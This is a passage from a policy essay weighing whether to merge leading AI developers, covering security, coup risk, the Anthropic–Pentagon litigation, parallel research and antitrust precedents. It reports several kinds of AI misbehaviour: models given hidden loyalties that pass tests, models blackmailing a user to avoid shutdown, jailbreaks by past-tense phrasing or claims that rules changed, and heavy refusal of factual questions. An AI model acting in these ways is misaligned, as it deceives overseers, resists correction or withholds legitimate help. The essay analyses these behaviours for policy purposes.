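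Mazarr's objection that sabotage would require hitting hundreds of targets is much weaker against a merged project. If the most important work happened at one or two sites, China would need to hit only those. Consolidation therefore makes the threat of sabotage more credible, even to someone who doesn't find it credible today.

An all-out attack still seems unlikely. Rendall and colleagues expect many leaders to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and find it hard to imagine a government risking nuclear war over work that looks harmless. They think this could change if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Spying and quiet cyberattacks carry much less risk, so a merged project should expect plenty of both. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if projects became too secure for quiet sabotage, rivals would be left with only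 the threat of missiles.

### Is one project easier to protect?

A single project has fewer security systems that can fail, but it gives more people access to the same secrets. The table uses invented numbers, including a one-in-10,000 chance that each person who can copy a lab's model weights will do so for a foreign government in a given year.

| Arrangement | Chance that the best model leaks | Chance that any model leaks |
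|---|---|---|
| Five labs, each with 1,000 people who have access | 10% | 39% |
| One project in which all 5,000 keep access | 39% | 39% |
| Five labs, each with 300 people who have access | 3% | 14% |
| One project with 300 people who have access | 3% | 3% |

A merger that lets everyone keep their access quadruples the risk that the best model leaks. Restricting access helps whether or not the labs merge. Once access is restricted, merging reduces only the chance that a weaker model leaks. That would help against terrorists or small states, which could benefit from any frontier model. It would do less to protect the lead over China, unless the second-best model were nearly as useful as the best.

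Hadshar and Davidson reach a similar view for a different reason. China is one of the actors most capable of stealing models and would have the strongest motive, so they think a merger is more likely to stop other actors from stealing them than to stop China. If foreign spies put five times as much effort into each employee of the merged project, its figure in the table would rise from 3% to 14%.

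A leak from the merged project would also expose the combined research of all five labs, and a fire or successful attack could stop all of its work at once. An attacker with a 50% chance of disabling any one project would have only about a 3% chance of disabling all five labs if they stayed separate.

The project could spread its work over several sites, but this conflicts with the security needed against spies. Katzke and Futerman expect the strictest measures, such as cutting computers off from outside networks, to require extreme centralisation, which would leave the project more exposed to a single military strike. But fortifying the site might alarm China. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree not to fortify such sites, much as the US and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences.

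### If China were a member

Including China in a joint project would remove much of its motive for sabotage and theft, because it would partly own the data centres and could already use the models. Its engineers could also check directly whether the project was slowing down as agreed.

An international project that left China out would have none of these advantages. MacAskill's nine-country plan might even worry Beijing more than a purely American project would, because it would tie key countries in the chip supply chain to a US-led project.

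But membership would create a different danger, because a shared lab would reveal nearly everything to its members. Arms inspections have to reveal enough to prove that a state is keeping its promises, but not so much that they weaken it. If the lab's partners fell out, each could leave knowing how to build the project's best models. They would then start a new race almost level, with no lead to give them time for safety work. The US would give up more than China by joining, because it is ahead.

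A partnership between the US and China could also frighten other nuclear powers. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a state with weak AI, such as Russia, might prefer war if it lost hope of stealing or disrupting the two countries' AI work. But Russia would be poorly placed to fight both at once.

Katzke and Futerman prefer a treaty in which states agree not to build superintelligence and inspectors check that they don't. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. A treaty would let each country keep its own labs and most of its secrets. Katzke and Futerman think inspection could work because a superintelligence project would look different from civilian AI and wouldn't yet be part of the economy. This argument is less convincing now that the leading labs sell their most capable models to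 the public. Inspectors could more easily recognise a separate government project, so a national merger might make a later treaty easier to check, if it didn't provoke China first.

Rendall and colleagues think an international monopoly would face some of the obstacles that early plans for international control of atomic energy faced. They are more hopeful about joint research on AI safety, which the two countries could begin without merging any labs.

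## How a single developer could gain lasting control

Even if a merged project stayed ahead of China, kept its secrets and slowed down when it needed to, the people running it might use it to seize power. Coups have usually needed soldiers to follow the plotters' orders, officials to keep the state running, and most other people to put up with the result. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could replace much of this cooperation, which would make a coup possible even in an established democracy. They worry most about heads of government, military leaders and the heads of AI projects.

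### Loyal workforces, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

One route is to replace people with AI that obeys a single leader. A general or civil servant may refuse an illegal order, leak it or resign, but developers could train an AI model to do none of these. A president could do this openly, by saying that military AI must obey the commander-in-chief and then automating the armed forces one unit at a time.

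A rival developer would do little to prevent this. It could decline to supply such AI, or sell a version that refuses illegal orders, but a leader who wants obedient AI can buy it from any developer that offers it. A monopoly that refused to supply it would be a bigger obstacle, because the leader would have nobody else to buy from.

Davidson and colleagues also worry that an executive or engineer could give a model a hidden loyalty, training it to serve them secretly while behaving normally in tests. Labs use their models to help build later ones, so the loyalty could pass to every successor. The plotter wouldn't need to control all of the army's AI, because a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when other forces stayed out of it.

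Competitors are more useful here because they employ experts who could find the hidden loyalty, and they would profit from publicising it. An army could also buy from several developers, so that one person's plot affected only part of its forces, and use one developer's models to examine another's. But outsiders usually can't see how a developer trained its model. If the hidden loyalty showed itself only in rare circumstances, the model might pass every test they thought of.

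In the third scenario, a small group keeps the strongest AI to itself. The group could then hack, design weapons and plan a takeover with more expert labour than most governments have. A competitor with a similar model could help others defend themselves, and competition would push the group to sell its model instead of hoarding it. Neither safeguard helps much if the competitor is far behind, and no rival can see what a lab does with an unreleased model. Short periods of exclusive access already happen, even with several labs in business. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic briefed senior officials about its Mythos model before anyone outside the company could use it. It had no obligation to tell its competitors.

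### What a merger takes from everyone else

In their Forethought note on a single Western project, Hadshar and Davidson add that a merger would leave fewer independent experts who could recognise abuse and had a reason to expose it. The engineers from the merged labs would still understand the technology, but they would work for the project and follow its secrecy rules. The project would also face no competitive pressure to prove that its AI served the public and not its developers.

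Everyone outside the project would have weaker AI, so journalists, judges and opposition parties would have to investigate it with tools much worse than its own.

A single project would probably also have closer ties to the executive, because a president with limited time could follow one project far more closely than five. The project could gain access to money, intelligence and force that no private lab has, and the president would gain the best AI. The project and the executive, which might otherwise have restrained each other, would then act more like a single centre of power.

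Hadshar and Davidson accept that rules could require the project to share access and limit its authority, but they think these rules would be easier to reverse than competition because they would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival". They ask what would make a project with enormous power keep obeying the rules. However, power might become very concentrated even with several projects, in which case a merger would add less to the danger.

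Some critics compare a single successful project to the One Ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, which corrupts even people who want to use it for good. People behave decently partly because they depend on others who can criticise or stop them, and a leader with overwhelming power no longer depends on anyone. The project would also attract people who want that kind of power.

The comparison also supports an objection to control by well-meaning leaders. Everyone else would live at their mercy, even if the leaders never did anything cruel. The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of this kind of dependence, so he considers a slave with a kind master unfree. This is a good argument for getting the public's consent before starting such a project, but a weaker one for keeping labs separate, since three labs that colluded could dominate everyone just as well.

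### Why elections, strikes and courts might fail

Most ordinary ways to restrain a ruler work because the ruler needs other people. A general strike can bring down a government that can't run the ports or the power grid without the strikers. If AI ran the ports and the grid, the strikers would lose their wages but might do the government very little harm. A president who loses an election leaves office because officials certify the result and the police and army start taking orders from the winner, but AI loyal to the president would not switch sides. Judges have no troops and depend on officials to carry out their rulings.

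New competitors might also fail to break the leading developer's control. They would need chips, engineers and, under an exclusive project, permission. If the leading developer's AI was already improving itself, they would also fall further behind every month.

But AI would take over these jobs gradually. Until robots could do most physical work, a ruler would still need technicians, lorry drivers and foreign chipmakers, so people would have some leverage, though they might not know when they were about to lose it.

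Human officials don't always do much to slow or stop an order either. When Trump posted in February 2026 that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, agencies began to comply the same day. State Department staff were told in internal messages to cancel everything with the company "ASAP". A judge found that the government had acted illegally, but only six months later.

Even successful dictatorships normally end. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI could remove the causes of instability that have affected past regimes, including foreign intervention, the ageing and death of rulers, and social or technological changes that favour new values. An institution could store its goals digitally, with enough copies and error correction to preserve them exactly. AI workers that shared those goals could carry them out without ageing or rebelling,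 and could watch for any invention or movement that threatened the institution.

Finnveden and colleagues think such an institution could last for millions of years, and perhaps much longer, if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and let it defend itself. An American dictatorship would not meet this condition while China remained independent and strong. An exclusive international project might come closer, because it would leave fewer outsiders to intervene.

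The argument also assumes that engineers can make AI reliably follow fixed goals. If they can't, the dictator's rule may end sooner, but perhaps only because the AI has taken over.

### Private labs are open to capture too

Keeping several labs gives a plotter more targets. Suppose each of five labs has a 10% chance of capture, independently of the others. The chance that someone captures at least one is 41%, while the chance that someone captures all five is one in 100,000.

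Which of these figures matters depends on whether the free labs can stop the captured one. If only the leading lab could seize power, and nobody could stop it, the risk would be 10%, the same as with a single project. Trailing labs reduce the risk only if they can restrain the leader. If a captured lab in second or third place could also seize power, five labs would be more dangerous than one.

One private lab might also pull far ahead, especially once AI does most of the research. It would then be a monopoly in practice, without the checks that legislators might have written into a public one. Congress could set a public project's budget, the Senate could confirm its leaders, inspectors general could investigate it, and voters could remove the president in charge.

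Founders can keep control of a company without owning most of its stock. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, owns a minority of its shares, but they carry enough extra votes to give him a voting majority. Anthropic limits its managers more, because a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects most of its board.

Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, partly because Amodei fears what concentrated fortunes do to society, as Angelo reported in February. But a founder whose shares carry extra votes could give away much of his fortune and still keep control by outvoting all the other shareholders.

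These arrangements have some advantages. Impatient investors can't force a founder with most of the votes to abandon safety work, and Anthropic's managers can't pick the whole board themselves. But the public doesn't choose the trustees, and someone who dislikes what either company is doing has no vote that could change it.

On paper, a well-designed public project could easily have stronger internal checks than either company. But a company is still subject to a government outside it, and a national project is not. Founders who control their company face few checks themselves, but they could be a useful check on a president because they can refuse a demand without asking their shareholders.

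### When Anthropic refused the Pentagon

In autumn 2025, the Defense Department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions on military use of its Claude models and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them, but in February 2026 it refused to give up its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, because it thought Claude wasn't safe for either. Until then, it had been the only large commercial AI maker with models approved for use at the Pentagon, according to Fortune (2026).

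Autonomous weapons and AI surveillance are two of the uses that matter most for a coup. The weapons could replace soldiers who might refuse to fire, and the surveillance could replace the many people a state needs to watch its opponents. Nothing suggests that the department wanted Claude for a coup, but a future plotter would need many of the same capabilities.

Neither side disputes how the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes the final meeting, on 24 February. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable", but that he had many other vendors, who had never raised such concerns and would never have a veto over the department. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. Alternatively,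 he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions.

Amodei refused. On 27 February, in addition to Trump's order to the agencies, Hegseth told every military contractor to stop all business with Anthropic, including non-military work. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts, which reached different conclusions under different laws.

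| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Anthropic won most of its claims | The Pentagon won, 2–1 |
| Supply chain law | The risk label did not meet the law's definition | A separate 2018 law allowed the exclusion |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for criticising it | The Pentagon acted over a contract term, not the company's opinions |
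| What the Pentagon may do | Choose another supplier, but not impose the wider ban and boycott | Keep Claude out of its own systems, including those that contractors run |

The appeals court's majority thought the president and defence secretary should decide how to balance the risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The company says the ruling puts American firms at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely, because the court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed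 Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

An internal Pentagon memo warned that Claude could contain "hidden biases or backdoors", a fear that closely resembles the hidden loyalties described above, and that Anthropic might disable it during a war. The California court found that Anthropic has no way to reach a model once the military has installed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque model. But government lawyers argued that AI models are too vast and opaque for the department to evaluate like hardware, according to Fortune's *Judge* (2026). If that is right, the department can't rule out hidden loyalties in anyone's models, which seems a good reason to use several suppliers and compare their models.

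### Did having rivals help?

The Pentagon still had access to AI despite Anthropic's refusal. OpenAI's agreement allowed use for all lawful purposes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI signs Pentagon deal for classified AI networks*. If Anthropic had been the only developer, its refusal would have been much harder to get around.

It may still have influenced the terms. Altman said the agreement reflected OpenAI's bans on domestic mass surveillance and its insistence on human responsibility for the use of force, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). He also asked the Pentagon to offer similar opportunities to all AI companies, as Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't* reported. By Altman's account, the Pentagon agreed to roughly the same terms it had rejected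 from Anthropic.

But if OpenAI's limits only repeat what the law already requires, they add very little. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that existing law doesn't anticipate what AI makes possible, so some dangerous uses may be legal. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater", although he was not a neutral judge of a competitor's contract.

Having rivals probably protected Anthropic more than it restrained the Pentagon. Hegseth could drop the company because he had other suppliers. Without them, he would have had more reason to use the Defense Production Act, and Anthropic might have had to provide its models on his terms. Instead, Anthropic kept its commercial customers and its restrictions. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting the company, which would have been much riskier if they had all worked for the same national project.

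Rivals alone weren't enough, however. Anthropic told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Many of its customers also do business with the military, so Hegseth's boycott could have reached far beyond the Pentagon had a judge not blocked it. The protection Anthropic got from having other customers therefore depended on officials obeying a court.

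With more suppliers, the public is much more likely to hear about an abusive government demand, but refusal is much less likely to stop it. Suppose, for illustration, that each supplier has a 30% chance of refusing, independently of the others. If there is only one supplier and it refuses, the government has nowhere else to go unless it uses force. With five suppliers, at least one refuses 83% of the time, but all five refuse only about once in 400 cases, so the government can almost always find one that complies.

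A supplier's public refusal is valuable as a warning while courts, legislators and voters can still act on it. Once AI has replaced most of the people a ruler depends on, the warning may come too late, and the ruler needs only one willing supplier.

A supplier may also be unable to tell whether a customer is keeping to agreed limits. The California court found that Anthropic's restrictions on the military version of Claude were purely contractual, and that the company could not see how the department used it. The appeals court, by contrast, noted built-in restrictions that had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Built-in restrictions would keep working if a government broke its contract, though the government could then switch to another company's model.

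## What is lost when research follows fewer paths

Separate developers can try different ways of building AI and making it safe. Nobody yet knows which will work, so a merged project that settled on one early might choose badly.

### Why it can pay to start several projects

In 1961 Richard Nelson, an economist who had worked at RAND, used a hypothetical fighter aircraft to show when parallel projects are worth their cost. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer 2011) works through the example. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. It has a 40% chance of being a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise it is a poor design, which needs another $100 million and 50 months. The air force can order several prototypes and, if any of them is good, finish that one.

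| Strategy | Expected cost | Expected time | Total if each month costs another $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| Two at once | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| Four at once | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $140.4 million |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months | $146.1 million |

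Building two prototypes is faster than building one, and it is also cheaper because the second costs $10 million and saves an average of $12 million later. When delay is expensive, building three is better still. Nelson concluded that people should be slow to condemn "the wastefulness of independent and competitive efforts".

The last row reflects Scherer's objection that Nelson had not considered building one prototype and starting another only if the first was poor. This strategy is the slowest but the cheapest, and on these numbers it beats all the others if a month's delay costs less than about $510,000. Parallel work is therefore most valuable when speed matters most. A merged AI project that really could take its time would lose less by trying safety methods one after another than a project racing China, which would need to try several at once.

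*The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959), an earlier RAND study, recommended parallel projects when the technical advance is large, the best approach is very uncertain and prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system. AI safety meets the first two conditions. It meets the third only for methods that researchers can test on small models, because a frontier training run is a very expensive prototype.

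The right number of projects also depends on how likely each one is to work. In another of Scherer's examples, each project has a 5% chance of success and the aim is a 95% chance that at least one succeeds. The cheapest schedule runs six projects in the first period and more in each later one, up to 17 in the sixth. If none succeeds earlier, that makes 60 projects in all. If safety methods are as unlikely to work as these projects, five developers with one idea each would be far too few. Most of the variety would have to come from teams inside the developers, whether or not they merged.

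According to *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research*, some duplication of research is worthwhile because it raises the chance of success, but competing firms may waste effort by duplicating too much, because too many of them enter the field.

### Several routes inside the Manhattan Project

Nelson's argument requires different designs, but they don't have to come from different organisations. According to Scherer, the Manhattan Project at first supported five ways of producing material for a bomb, each expected to cost about $100 million, and took four of them into production. Which methods looked most promising changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941 the centrifuge was one of the two favourites for enriching uranium, but less than a year later the project cancelled the centrifuge production plant, although countries with less money later came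 to prefer the method.

Lenfle (2011), in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*, argues that managers can also combine approaches or add new ones along the way, instead of choosing one winner. The Manhattan Project eventually used three enrichment methods: electromagnetic separation, gaseous diffusion and liquid thermal diffusion (K-25 Atomic History Center, *The Manhattan Project*). The physicist Philip Abelson had developed thermal diffusion for the Navy, outside the project. The project adopted it only in 1944, to supply slightly enriched uranium to the other plants. So even this case of variety inside one organisation relied partly on work outside it.

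The second bomb design turned out to be essential. Los Alamos had planned to make a plutonium bomb by firing one piece of the metal into another, as in a gun. In 1944 its scientists found that plutonium from reactors would start reacting too early for this to work. Since 1943 a small group had been studying implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze the plutonium, and the laboratory reorganised itself around that method. The United States destroyed Hiroshima with a uranium gun bomb and Nagasaki with a plutonium implosion bomb.

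A merged AI lab could copy this approach, but its managers would find it harder to tell which routes were working. Chemists could measure how much uranium a plant had enriched, whereas a safety method may seem to work on today's models and fail on more capable ones. Managers could therefore drop the right method without learning of their mistake.

### The Space Shuttle

The United States tried relying on one vehicle for government space launches. In 1982 President Reagan's space policy made the Shuttle the main launcher for civilian and military government missions, and NASA planned to phase out its older rockets. The Shuttle made economic sense only if it flew often, so every satellite that went up on another rocket weakened the case for it. The Air Force worried about depending on the Shuttle and, despite NASA's objections, won permission in 1985 to buy ten large Titan rockets as a backup.

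On 28 January 1986 the Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart after launch, killing all seven people aboard. No Shuttle flew again for 32 months. A Titan rocket exploded in April and a Delta rocket failed in May, so for a while the United States had almost no way to launch large satellites. The Galileo probe to Jupiter, due to leave in May 1986, left in October 1989. The first of the Air Force's new Titans didn't fly until June 1989. Reagan took most commercial satellites off the Shuttle, and the government went back to buying ordinary rockets.

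The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident found that relying on the Shuttle had put NASA under relentless pressure to fly more often. This counts against the claim that a monopoly can take its time. The government had made the Shuttle the country's main launcher, but its managers still hurried, partly because so many customers were waiting for it. An exclusive AI project could face similar pressure from every agency and company that needed its models.

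NASA also had a reason to get rid of the alternatives, because it had to justify a vehicle it had already built. The Manhattan Project's leaders had no such reason, since they wanted a bomb by any route. An AI project that had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on one approach would probably have the same incentive as NASA to get rid of alternatives.

### How varied AI research is

The loss from a merger depends on how much the developers' research differed beforehand. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) sorted AI papers posted online up to August 2020 into several hundred topics. On two of their three measures, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stagnated from 2017. The third measure, which ignores how many papers each topic attracts, did not follow this pattern.

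In equal-sized samples, papers with authors from companies covered a narrower range of topics than other papers. Companies concentrated on deep learning, the hardware for it, and uses such as advertising and recommendations. Universities did more on health, ethics and methods outside deep learning. Organisations that published more papers also covered more topics, which slightly favours a merger. Diversity within individual organisations tended to rise even while diversity across the whole field stagnated, which could happen if they were all moving into the same topics. Counting organisations can therefore overstate how many different paths they are exploring.

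Competition may cause some of this narrowing. Klinger and colleagues cite economic models in which researchers concentrate on the leading technology because anyone who keeps working on an alternative gets only a small part of the benefit. In another model, firms race to pursue the research that brings returns soonest. A single well-run project could correct both problems by funding some teams to work on unpopular ideas.

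But central planners also follow fashion. Many of the main ideas behind deep learning date from the 1950s and 1980s but proved useful only in the 2010s, when researchers had enough data and suitable chips. In 1982 the Japanese government brought the country's computer makers together in the Fifth Generation project, which spent a decade on machines designed for logical reasoning. The project had little commercial effect, and neural networks later succeeded elsewhere.

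Newer measurements suggest that research has concentrated further. The number of papers on large language models at ACL, a leading conference on language processing, rose from 5 in 2022 to 447 in 2025, according to *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026). *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) classes 34 of 150 AI topics as losing popularity and suggests that deep learning is overshadowing other work. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) finds no such narrowing in physics or mathematics, but describes computer science as converging on deep learning and generative AI. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (2025) finds that papers funded by big technology companies are cited more than other papers and are more insular.

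These counts are imperfect evidence about frontier developers, which keep much of their best research secret. Two papers on language models may also have little in common.

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) looks more directly at safety. It sorts 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 into nine approaches. It also identifies two newer approaches that academics and civil society groups were exploring but that none of the three competitors had published on. Merging the companies would not stop that outside work, but a ban on large training runs outside the joint project might, if the work needed frontier models.

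### What OpenAI and Anthropic found in each other's models

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some of their outer safeguards to allow the tests.

OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions in its tests of factual accuracy, which kept false answers down but made the models less useful. The Claude models were also easier than o3 to trick with harmful requests phrased in the past tense, such as questions about how people used to do something. A manual check showed that most of the apparent overall gap in resisting such tricks came from errors by OpenAI's automatic grader.

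Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were willing to give simulated users detailed help with making drugs, developing bioweapons and planning terrorist attacks, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*. Anthropic judged OpenAI's o3 better aligned than its own Claude Opus 4. Models from both companies sometimes flattered users and endorsed harmful decisions.

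OpenAI says the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched problems it was already working on. But some of Anthropic's tests covered areas that OpenAI did not prioritise, including whistleblowing, bizarre behaviour, and spirituality and gratitude. The exercise is therefore better evidence of differences in what the companies test for than of a serious fault that either had overlooked.

One of OpenAI's tests showed that two good models can have different weaknesses. OpenAI told each model to act as a maths tutor who never gives away the answer, then tried to talk it into revealing the answer. Sonnet 4 resisted appeals to authority or pity, such as a message from a "program director" or a request on behalf of a blind student, but often gave in when told that the rules had changed, while OpenAI's o3 did the reverse.

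A merged lab could have two of its teams test each other's models, but both teams would report to managers who wanted to release those models. A rival lab has a commercial reason to look harder for flaws, though also a reason to exaggerate what it finds.

Other evidence on whether the developers fail in the same ways is mixed. Anthropic describes a study that tested models from four developers, including OpenAI and Google, on more than 300,000 scenarios in which two principles conflicted. The models responded very differently to many of them. But OpenAI's tests of scheming found almost no difference between the two companies' models, even though OpenAI had designed nearly all the scenarios to catch its own models. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, recall that in earlier experiments models from across the industry had resorted to harmful behaviour,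 including blackmailing a user to avoid being shut down.

Different models also make similar ordinary mistakes. On 568 forecasting questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together exactly. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) suggests that similar training data, methods and designs may be the cause, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also considers shared components as a cause. But some questions are hard for everyone, and *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that conclusions about excessive similarity depend heavily on how much agreement one expects from independent models.

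### Five chances of success and five of disaster

An invented example shows how much this overlap matters. Suppose each of five independent developers has a 30% chance of finding a key safety method and a 5% chance of causing a disaster. The chance that at least one finds the method is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, and the chance that at least one causes a disaster is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. With three developers the chances are 66% and 14%, and with one they are 30% and 5%.

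Shared methods lower both figures. If the five developers work so similarly that they always succeed or fail together, the figures are 30% and 5%, the same as for one developer. If they are equally likely to share one outcome or to have independent results, the figures are 57% and 14%.

Copying a successful method doesn't change the chance that someone finds it, but it greatly reduces the chance of disaster. The table assumes that the method removes a developer's risk entirely and arrives in time.

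| Arrangement | Chance that someone finds the method | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Five developers that keep discoveries secret | 83% | 16% |
| Five developers that copy any discovery | 83% | 3.8% |
| One developer making one attempt | 30% | 3.5% |
| One developer with three independent teams | 66% | 1.7% |

Five developers that copy each other are still slightly more dangerous than one, because all five remain a risk in the 17% of cases where nobody finds the method. But the five are safer than one if each developer's own chance of causing a disaster is above about 9%, because finding the method then matters more than having fewer developers.

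Copying is also less certain than assumed in the table. The race to the top might spread a cheap method that customers like, but a slow or expensive one would spread less easily. If all five developers copied a method with a hidden flaw, they could all fail at once, leaving no safe developer to help contain the damage. If each instead had an independent 5% risk of failure, all five would fail only about once in three million cases.

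The safest arrangement in the table is one developer with three independent teams, so research variety alone is a fairly weak reason to keep developers separate. The case for separate developers is stronger if a single project would not keep all three teams going, or if its teams would be less independent than rival companies. If managers picked a favourite and closed the other two teams before they had found anything, the chance of disaster would return to 3.5%. Rival companies also provide political checks, which the table leaves out.

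## Company monopolies broken up or opened by law

If merging the leading AI developers turned out to be a mistake, a court might be able to split them up again. In the US it would probably use Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the antitrust law that also restricts slowdown pacts between labs. Section 2 makes it illegal to gain or keep a monopoly by shutting out competitors, but it allows a company to become dominant by building better AI.

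A court can order a company to give up part of its business, which is called divestiture, or leave the company whole and regulate its conduct. Divestiture is rare. In *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022) count only one break-up of a monopolist under Section 2 of the Sherman Act in the past hundred years, the break-up of the telephone company AT&T.

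| Case | Source of the monopoly | Suit to remedy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil | Control of oil transport | 1906–1911, 5 years | Split into 34 companies |
| AT&T, first suit | Phone companies that bought only from AT&T's own factories | 1949–1956, 7 years | Patents opened, company left whole |
| IBM | Mainframes sold together with software and support | 1969–1982, 13 years | Government dropped the case |
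| AT&T, second suit | Control of local phone networks | 1974–1984, 9 years | Local networks split off |
| Microsoft | Most PC software needed Windows | 1998–2002, 4½ years | Break-up ordered and reversed, then conduct rules |
| Google search | Payments for default placement | 2020–2025, 5 years | Conduct rules, under appeal |
| Google advertising | Linked tools for selling ads | 2023–2026, 3½ years | Conduct rules, under appeal |

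### AT&T's patents

In the 1950s AT&T controlled 98% of American long-distance telephone facilities and 85% of local ones. Its local companies bought all their equipment from its manufacturing arm, Western Electric. AT&T, the local companies, Western Electric and the research arm, Bell Labs, made up the Bell System. In 1949 the US government sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T and divide it into three competing companies, according to *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017).

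The Defense Department considered Bell vital to national defence and lobbied hard against a break-up. In 1956 the government and AT&T agreed to a consent decree, a settlement that a court approves and enforces. AT&T stayed whole, but it had to license all its existing patents free of charge and keep out of every industry except telecommunications. This opened 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all unexpired US patents.

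In the published version of their study, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) measured other companies' use of this technology by counting how often their later patents cited Bell's. They compared these counts with citations to exactly matched patents from other owners. Over the first five years, the decree raised citations to Bell's patents by 17%, or about 1,000 citations. The increase was largest among start-ups and individual inventors, at 32%, compared with about 6% among large, old companies. The extra patents may have been worth up to $5.7 billion in today's money.

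About 42% of Bell's patents concerned telecommunications, but follow-on innovation in that industry did not increase. Although anyone could now copy Bell's designs, Bell's local companies refused to connect telephones that Western Electric hadn't made, so a competitor had almost nobody to sell to. Bell had no such control over customers in other industries. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, thought the 1949 suit was one of the most important events for the commercial semiconductor industry.

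Forcing an AI monopoly to publish its model weights might similarly help some companies more than others. Companies that build products on the models would benefit a lot. A company that wanted to train a rival frontier model would benefit less, because it would still need chips and the published weights would soon be out of date.

### AT&T's break-up

The government sued again in November 1974, after competitors complained that Bell would not connect their equipment or long-distance calls to its local networks. Bell was then the largest private employer in the country, with about a million workers. Regulators had tried for decades to make it deal fairly with competitors.

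The government's case against AT&T didn't go to trial until 1981. The Defense Department and the Reagan administration pressed William Baxter, the Justice Department official in charge, to settle, but he insisted he would litigate "to the eyeballs". In September the judge, Harold Greene, refused to throw the case out and indicated that the government's evidence so far showed violations. AT&T settled in January 1982. On 1 January 1984 it gave up its local networks, which became seven regional companies. These companies had to give every long-distance company equal access and could not make equipment.

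The regional companies soon found other suppliers. Watzinger and Schnitzer report that the share of equipment bought from Western Electric fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986. The number of companies making telephone equipment rose from 259 to 403 between 1982 and 1987.

To measure the effect on innovation, Watzinger and Schnitzer compared the change in patenting in technologies where Bell had been active with the change in similar technologies where it had not, which removes trends that affected both groups. Patents by US inventors rose by 19% (95% confidence interval 7% to 31%) in Bell's technologies relative to the others, an increase of 1,065 patents a year from 1982 to 1990. Bell's own patents fell by about 107 a year, or 24%, so everyone else's must have risen by roughly 1,170. The number of important patents from Bell did not fall, although many people had feared for Bell Labs, one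 of the most productive industrial laboratories ever.

Research also became more varied. The number of very narrow Patent Office categories with at least one new patent in a given year rose by 8.9% relative to the comparison group. This is direct evidence that splitting a monopoly can open neglected lines of research, and a merged AI project might close such lines.

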